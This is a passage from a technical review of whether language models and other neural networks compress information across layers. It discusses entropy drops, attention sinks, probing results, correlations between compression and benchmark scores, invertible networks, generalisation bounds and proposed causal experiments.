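Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that the drop marks a working phase of the model rather than a measurement error. They call their account Mix-Compress-Refine, where "compress" means geometric compression.

| Phase | Approximate depth | Attention | First token's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | Spread over many tokens | Not yet dominant |
| Compress | 20–85% | Mostly on the first token | Far longer than the others |
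| Refine | 85–100% | On particular tokens, such as the current or previous one | Closer in length to the others |

In the middle phase, the first token is an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention despite having little meaning. Its value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think this stops tokens from mixing so much that they become alike. When they removed the long vector from Llama 3 8B, the sinks also disappeared. But in some other models, sinks remained after the entropy drop had gone, so they do not always depend on it.

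They connect the phases to different uses of the model. When they repeated the 32 embedding tasks on larger left-to-right models, performance peaked between 25% and 75% of depth, where scores were 10–20% better than in early or late layers. Next-word prediction improved all the way to the output. On multiple-choice questions, sufficiently large models improved little until 40–60% of depth, then improved sharply.

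On this account of attention, a position receives little information about other tokens while most heads attend to one token whose vector is always the same. But receiving little new information is different from discarding information, and these experiments do not measure whether the middle layers discard any.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also suggest that a few dominant directions preserve high-level context in the middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the drop, because the most dominant direction is that of a vector that hardly depends on the input. Any high-level content must lie mainly in the other directions, which barely affect the matrix entropy.

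### Token identity and meaning at mid-depth

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured surface information and meaning separately from entropy. They studied Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two models trained to produce embeddings for comparing texts. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the input token at a position by transforming that position's vector and comparing the result with the model's input embeddings.

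The probes performed very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle half of the network. Their performance partly recovered in later layers, then declined again near the output. Surface information thus fell and then recovered in left-to-right models, where Voita and colleagues had seen only a steady fall. The final decline is consistent with the model shifting toward predicting the next token. But the probes measure only usable information, so the mid-depth fall does not necessarily mean that information was lost.

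Rizwan and colleagues found that scores on MTEB classification, retrieval and sentence similarity tasks rose through the early layers, dipped at about 40–60% of depth and then recovered. This is the opposite of what the abstraction-and-return view implies, which is that meaning should be clearest where token identity is hardest to read. The best layer was usually among the last few, though not always the final one. Clustering and reranking scores did not dip.

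They also tested whether shared wording could make the models represent sentences with different meanings as similar. For example, one sentence describes a motorcycle parked inside a building, a second paraphrases it, and a third changes only "inside" to "outside". The model passes if the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the third. When each sentence was represented by the average of its token vectors, the success rate often dipped at mid-depth. Wording therefore still strongly affected which sentences were close in the layers where the probes recovered it least accurately.

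Rizwan and colleagues compare their results with those of Skean and colleagues, who had located the strongest representations where entropy is lowest and starts to recover. Rizwan and colleagues found a dip in semantic scores there, and conclude that meaning becomes clearer as the vectors spread out again. They saw a similar dip in one of their embedding models, which uses full attention, although its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth, so low entropy is not necessary for the dip.

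The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A curve with peaks at 35% and 70% of depth would dip at 50% and still peak within the range that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report. An average over 32 tasks could also hide a dip that occurs in only some of them. The studies used different models and tasks, and Rizwan and colleagues included retrieval, which Skean and colleagues did not. But peaks in the last few layers remain hard to reconcile with a peak near the middle.

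The long first vector may also have affected the semantic scores, because Rizwan and colleagues represented each text by the average of its token vectors for the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. If two texts share a first vector of length 100, and each has 99 further vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, the cosine similarity of the two averages is 0.99, even though the texts share only the first token. Adding the same vector to every average would not by itself change which texts lie closest together. But the first token has more weight in the average of a short text than in that of a long one, so text length can influence the comparison.

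In the motorcycle-style tests, the last token's vector usually levelled off or improved slowly at the depths where the average dipped. This would fit a distortion from the first token, but it could have other causes, such as the last token having gathered too little context. The token-identity result is safer because the probes read each position separately.

### High dimension and low entropy in the same layers

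Intrinsic dimension also peaks in the middle layers of left-to-right models, which seems to contradict the low entropy there. The models in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) include Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, which both have the entropy drop. In these two models, the layers with higher intrinsic dimension better predicted brain scans of people listening to stories, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello interpret the peak as a sign of abstraction, as Cheng's 2024 study did.

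The two measures can disagree because they describe different sets of vectors. Prompt entropy is computed from the vectors of all the tokens in one text, including the first. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello computed intrinsic dimension from the last token's vector in each of 10,000 texts, which left out the long first vector. A model can place the tokens of each text in a narrow range of directions and still give different texts very different vectors.

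The calculations also use different properties of the vectors. Matrix entropy depends on their lengths, while the intrinsic-dimension estimator uses only distances between near neighbours. Suppose a layer takes 99 perpendicular vectors of length 1 and adds to each the same vector of length 100, which is perpendicular to all of them. Matrix entropy falls from 4.60 nats to about 0.0015, because every vector now points in nearly the same direction. The distances between the vectors don't change, so the estimated dimension stays the same. Intrinsic dimension can therefore peak at the same depth where matrix entropy dips.

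### Recomputing the curves without the long vectors

The most direct test is to recompute the entropy at every layer without the dominant token. If the drop disappears, that token's long vector caused it. A drop that remains means the other tokens concentrate in fewer directions at mid-depth.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related calculation, which suggests that the answer will depend on the model. The table gives the share of variance along the most variable direction, for tokens pooled from up to 128 texts.

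| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65% | 91.60% |

In GPT-2, the first position accounts for almost all of the concentration. In the Pythia models, one direction still dominates after the first position is removed. This matters because Skean and colleagues built much of their case on Pythia. It does not establish a bottleneck, though, since full stops and line breaks can also acquire massive activations, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports. Researchers should therefore remove tokens by vector length as well as by position, for example every token whose vector is more than ten times as long as the median. They should also repeat the calculation with every vector scaled to length 1, so that no token can dominate through its length, and again after subtracting the average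 vector, which would remove a direction that all the tokens share.

Researchers could apply the same correction to the semantic scores by leaving the long vectors out of each text's average and rerunning the MTEB tasks. If the dip at 40–60% of depth disappears, it came from the averaging. If it remains and the token-identity probes also weaken, then neither wording nor meaning is easy to read from the middle layers, as Rizwan and colleagues believe.

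A second experiment would test Mix-Compress-Refine. Researchers could prevent the long vector from forming, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did in Llama 3 8B, and then measure token identity and embedding performance at every layer. If the phase depends on the long vector, the middle layers should lose much of their advantage on embedding tasks. If both measurements still follow the same pattern across layers, the entropy drop and any abstraction are separate processes that occur at similar depths. Preventing the vector might also damage the model in general, so researchers would need to compare it with another change that harms next-word prediction equally but leaves the long vector in place.

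## Does compression explain how well a model performs?

Proponents of the compression view hold that models discard information about their input and that doing so improves their performance. Compression might relate to performance in three ways. It accompanies good performance if models that do well also tend to have low input information. It predicts performance if a model's input information is a better guide to its score than its size and training are. It causes good performance if lowering input information while holding everything else fixed raises the score.

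Evidence that compression accompanies better performance is the easiest of these to find and the least informative. OLMo2 7B got better at predicting text while its input information fell, but anything else that changed steadily during training would also correlate with that improvement. Image networks provide more examples, mostly of geometric compression. According to *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers of convolutional networks and then drops sharply, and that networks with a lower dimension in their late layers tended to generalise better. But Saxe and colleagues had already found networks that generalised without compressing.

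### Forty-seven models on six benchmarks

Conklin and colleagues tested how well four measures predict performance across 47 open-weight language models from six families. They averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, which cover expert knowledge, general reasoning, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, long detective-style stories and following precise instructions. They then calculated the rank correlation between this average and each measure, using the current token as X and the next token as Y.

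| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Input information | −0.38 |
| Output information | 0.08 |
| Output information divided by input information | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is the mutual information between a model's vectors and a label recording whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. All the correlations are statistically significant except the one for output information.

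The first three measures come from ordinary web text, not the benchmark questions, so they could not reflect anything specific to the tests. That makes the correlation of 0.52 more impressive, but it still explains only about a quarter of the variance in the rankings (0.52² ≈ 0.27).

The differences in input information are also small. Conklin and colleagues used 100 random directions in their estimator, so their highest value for any open-weight model, 0.15, is about 1 bit. Identifying one of 100,000 equally likely tokens takes 16.6 bits. The models differ by less than a bit on a coarse measure, and some of that difference could come from how closely each model's vectors align.

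### Size, family and training

Larger models usually score higher and may also compress more, so size alone could produce a correlation between compression and performance. To account for this, Conklin and colleagues also calculated partial correlations that control for the number of parameters. These correlate what is left of each ranking after removing the part that can be predicted from size.

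Controlling for parameter count still leaves differences in training data and recipes, which also affect benchmark scores. Models of similar size can differ greatly in the amount of text they were trained on, as the Pythia models and OLMo2 1B do, and in the quality of that text. Conklin and colleagues suggest that these same differences in data and recipes cause models to compress differently.

Differences between model families raise a similar problem. Suppose an older family has three models with ratios of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64 and scores of 32, 31 and 30, while a newer family has ratios of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.78 and scores of 52, 51 and 50. Within each family, a higher ratio goes with a lower score. But pooling all six models gives a rank correlation of +0.54, close to the one that Conklin and colleagues report, because the newer family performs better and also happens to have higher ratios.

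Nothing suggests that the real families look like this, but the pooled figure doesn't rule it out. Calculating the correlation separately within each family would show whether they do. Models in the same family also share data and design, so the 47 models provide less independent evidence than 47 unrelated ones would, and the usual significance tests overstate the certainty.

### Two ways to raise a ratio

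Conklin and colleagues treat a higher ratio as better compression, but it can rise without any fall in input information:

| Model | Input information | Output information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.60 |
| Less input information | 0.08 | 0.060 | 0.75 |
| More output information | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| More of both | 0.12 | 0.090 | 0.75 |

Only the model in the second row has compressed relative to the starting point. The model in the last row has the same ratio even though it has expanded.

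The near-zero correlation between output information and the score doesn't establish that the benefit comes from the input side. Input and output information probably rise and fall together across models, since all the models lie near the diagonal. If their correlation were 0.8, for example, output information would correlate with the score at about 0.69 among models with equal input information. The ratio could therefore predict performance partly because better models carry more information about the next token, which training rewards directly.

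The results for individual benchmarks narrow the claim further. The ratio predicted scores on mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not on instruction following, where the correlation was 0.07. Preference information did predict instruction following, with a correlation of 0.39. Conklin and colleagues link this to post-training, the later stage when developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. In the Llama family, models consistently had more preference information after post-training than before it. In the Gemma family, this held clearly only for the latest release.

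Preference information is the best predictor of the four, and it measures information a model has kept. The raters often preferred the more correct or relevant answer, so a model with high preference information can distinguish good answers from bad ones, which makes its high scores unsurprising. This fits the bottleneck idea that relevant information matters, but it doesn't support the idea that discarding the rest helps.

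Better models also held a smaller share of information about the current token and a larger share about the few tokens before it. The lower input information in the first table may therefore mean that the vectors describe the token less and its context more, not that they lose detail in general.

Conklin and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop pre-training or which checkpoint to keep, but leave the tests to future work. For this use, the ratio would only have to predict performance, not cause it. Comparing checkpoints of one model would also rule out model size and family as explanations, but the researchers would have to show that the ratio does better than picking the latest checkpoint.

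### Networks that discard nothing

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built image classifiers that keep all the information in their input until the final step and still perform well on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Compression before the final step is therefore not necessary for good performance.

Their network splits each representation into two halves, a and b. Leaving aside some rearranging of pixels, one block computes

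new a = b

new b = a + F(b)

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutional layers. To undo the block, one reads b from the new a, calculates F(b) again and subtracts it. For example, if a = 3, b = 2 and F(2) = 5, the block produces 2 and 8, and the inverse recovers 8 − 5 = 3. F itself can lose as much information as it likes. A transformer's residual stream also grows by addition, but each layer computes its update from the same vector it changes, so this simple subtraction isn't available.

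Ordinary networks of this type shrink the image by throwing away some values. Jacobsen and colleagues instead move neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which lowers the resolution without losing information. Only the last step, which averages over the image and projects the result onto the 1,000 categories, discards information. When they ran one network backwards on ImageNet's validation images, the average relative error was about 3 parts in a million.

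| Network | Parameters | Error rate | Invertible before the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 26 million | 24.7% | No |
| RevNet | 28 million | 25.2% | No |
| i-RevNet (a) | 181 million | 24.7% | Yes |
| i-RevNet (b) | 29 million | 26.7% | Yes |

A network therefore doesn't need to lose information in its hidden layers to classify well. Losing information may still help, since the invertible network in the table matched ResNet's accuracy only with about seven times as many parameters and made slightly more errors at a similar size. Jacobsen and colleagues tried few settings and think more engineering would narrow the gap.

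The result is also compatible with another kind of compression. Jacobsen and colleagues took a typical image and calculated how far small changes to it would move the final representation of network (b). An image of this size can change in about 150,000 independent directions. The 1,000 directions with the largest effect accounted for 80% of the total squared effect, and the top 10,000 for 97%. A change in one of the other 140,000 or so directions typically moved the representation only about one sixtieth as far as a change in one of the top 1,000. A decoder with even a little noise would miss most of these smaller effects, although they are still present in the exact vector.

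Meanwhile, the categories became easier to separate, and both a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier grew more accurate with depth, as they did in ResNet. In a test with 100 categories, about 200 directions of the final representation were enough for nearly full accuracy. The network kept irrelevant content but made it hard to use. Jacobsen and colleagues' results count against the claim that hidden layers must lose information in Shannon's sense, but are compatible with the idea that geometric compression helps the network classify.

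### A bound on the generalisation gap

The 2015 argument for compression assumes that the representation is chosen before training. It fails because a network learns its representation from the training examples. For instance, an encoder could memorise its training images and output the correct label, 0 or 1, for each of them, but output 0 for any other image. Its output carries at most 1 bit about the input, so it is extremely compressed. The encoder is perfect on the training data but useless on new images. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues published a counterexample of this type in 2020.

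Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the argument by adding a second quantity. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that with high probability

test loss − training loss ≤ √[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n]

Here Z is a hidden layer's representation, φ is the encoder (the part of the network up to that layer), S is the training set and n is the number of examples. The bound holds for every layer, so the layer with the tightest bound sets the limit.

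I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z still gives about the input once the answer is known. It equals input information minus output information when Z comes from X alone. In the example of eight words and two verbs, it is 3 − 1 = 2 bits for a full copy of the word and zero for a representation of grammatical number alone. I(φ;S) measures how much the encoder depends on the particular training set. It is large for the memorising encoder, so the bound no longer guarantees that such an encoder will generalise.

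The bound now uses surplus information directly. The earlier conjecture instead used 2 to the power of the input information, so 20 bits counted as about a million. Deeper layers tend to have less surplus information, but a deeper encoder also contains more trained weights and so can depend more on the training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues saw this trade-off in their experiments.

The left side of the inequality is the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data, so it doesn't measure how well the model performs. A network that ignores its input has no surplus information and no gap, but it performs badly on both old and new data. Compression helps under this theorem only if the training loss stays low.

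The theorem assumes independent training examples from the same distribution as the test data, a bounded loss, and finite sets of possible inputs and encoders. The finiteness assumption is reasonable on a digital computer, and it keeps mutual information finite in a deterministic network. But the exact mutual information still hardly varies, because all deterministic networks that give different inputs different representations have the same surplus.

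Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to binned representations. Their version calculates the surplus from rounded activations and adds 2C to the bound, where C is the most that rounding can change the loss on any example. Wider bins lower the information but raise C, so they don't automatically improve the bound. This answers part of Saxe and colleagues' objection to binning. It also gives geometric compression a role, since a network gets a good bound if coarse rounding barely changes its predictions.

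For language models, the bound explains less. Tokens in one document are not independent, the usual loss has no upper limit, and benchmark questions do not come from the same distribution as web text. The two terms also have very different maximum sizes. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a context of 512 tokens has at most about 8,500 bits of entropy, so the surplus can't exceed that. The weights of a model with 1 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, could hold up to 16 billion bits about the training set. The true figure may be far lower, but unless it is a tiny fraction of that maximum, compressing the residual stream would hardly change the bound.

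A model that sees most of its training text only once has little chance to overfit it. Its loss on the next batch of training text is close to its loss on new text, so compression can reduce the gap only slightly. The 47 models differ mostly in how well they perform overall, and the theorem does not cover those differences.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, varying the architecture, batch size and penalty on large weights. The sum of the two terms, minimised over layers, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gap. Input information alone, averaged over layers, had a rank correlation of 0.85, but its linear correlation was only 0.21, compared with 0.85 for the sum. In a separate experiment on small networks, they held estimated input information roughly constant, and the combined measure predicted the gap only moderately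 (0.41).

These correlations support the theory but do not show causation, because a setting such as the weight penalty could affect both input information and the gap. The paper claims only that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation, and "not the only or necessary way", which is consistent with the results on invertible networks.

### Later reformulations

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study the network's weights instead of its representation. They prove that the encoder term is at most the number of bits needed to describe the weights. A network whose weights can be described in few bits therefore depends little on its training set.

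Yang and colleagues estimate this length using prequential regret. They train a network on one block of examples, count the bits it needs to encode the labels of the next block, add that block to the training data and repeat. If four blocks take 1,000, 600, 400 and 300 bits, and the final network could encode all the labels in 200, the regret is 2,300 − 200 = 2,100 bits. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on a form of description length. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, the correlation between regret and generalisation error was above 0.9.

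That correlation is less surprising than it looks. The network predicts each block of labels before training on it, so the regret largely measures how well it predicts unseen examples. The theorem also requires a nearly perfect fit, which large language models do not reach on their training text. The result concerns what the weights store, so it gives no reason to expect information to fall along the residual stream.

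*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* changes the horizontal axis of the information plane to a measure of synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. For example, two random bits together determine their XOR, but neither bit alone gives any information about it. Networks with five different activation functions, including ReLU, showed a compression phase under this measure, while only tanh networks showed one under the standard measure.

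The paper argues that more synergistic functions generalise better. Its theoretical argument compares two functions with the same total information about an input and some added noise. The more synergistic function has less information about the input and the noise taken separately. But the argument relies on the claim that lower input information improves generalisation, which is the point in dispute. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNets of eight depths, from 20 to 110 layers, networks that combined images and noise more synergistically had smaller generalisation gaps (r = −0.79). Depth varied along with synergy, so it could have influenced both synergy and the generalisation gap.

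### How to test causation in a language model

To test whether compression causes good performance, researchers have to change the amount of input information themselves. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes such a change outside language modelling, in networks that first predict human-readable concepts and then use them to choose a label. It adds a term to the training loss that penalises the concept layer's input information.

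To test this in a language model, researchers could train many copies of one architecture on the same text in the same order. They would add noise to the whole residual stream, not only to the attention updates as Murphy did, and penalise an upper bound on the information that gets through. They would vary only the weight of the penalty, and repeat each setting from several random starts. The baseline needs the same noise with no penalty, because noise alone can improve a network.

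The penalty should target the surplus where possible. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a representation can fall short of the ideal bottleneck by keeping irrelevant information or by losing relevant information. A penalty on all input information could correct the first fault but cause the second, so researchers would have to track output information at every setting.

They would also have to check that the intervention changed more than a measurement. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) distinguishes between changing a statistic of the representation, changing the model's predictions and controlling how much the model depends on its training sample. For example, shrinking the vectors in one layer of a deterministic model and enlarging them again in the next would lower an estimate made with fixed noise without changing any prediction.

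Researchers can measure performance by the loss on held-out text and by benchmark scores. If a moderate penalty that encourages compression lowers the held-out loss below the baseline, compression improves performance under those conditions. If the loss only rises as the penalty grows, compression hurts performance, even if the best available models happen to be compressed. To test whether compression is necessary, researchers could instead reward each layer for keeping the current token easy to recover, then see whether the model gets worse.

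Researchers should run the experiment both with fresh text and with a small collection that the model sees many times. The small-sample argument predicts that compression will help mainly in the second case, where the model can overfit. If it helped only there, that would be weak evidence that it helps models that read most of their training text once.

The same set of models would also provide a test of whether the ratio of output to input information explains the 47-model correlation. Size, family and data would be fixed, and only the penalty would change the ratio. If the ratio rose and the benchmark scores did not, the correlation among the open-weight models must have come from some other difference between them.
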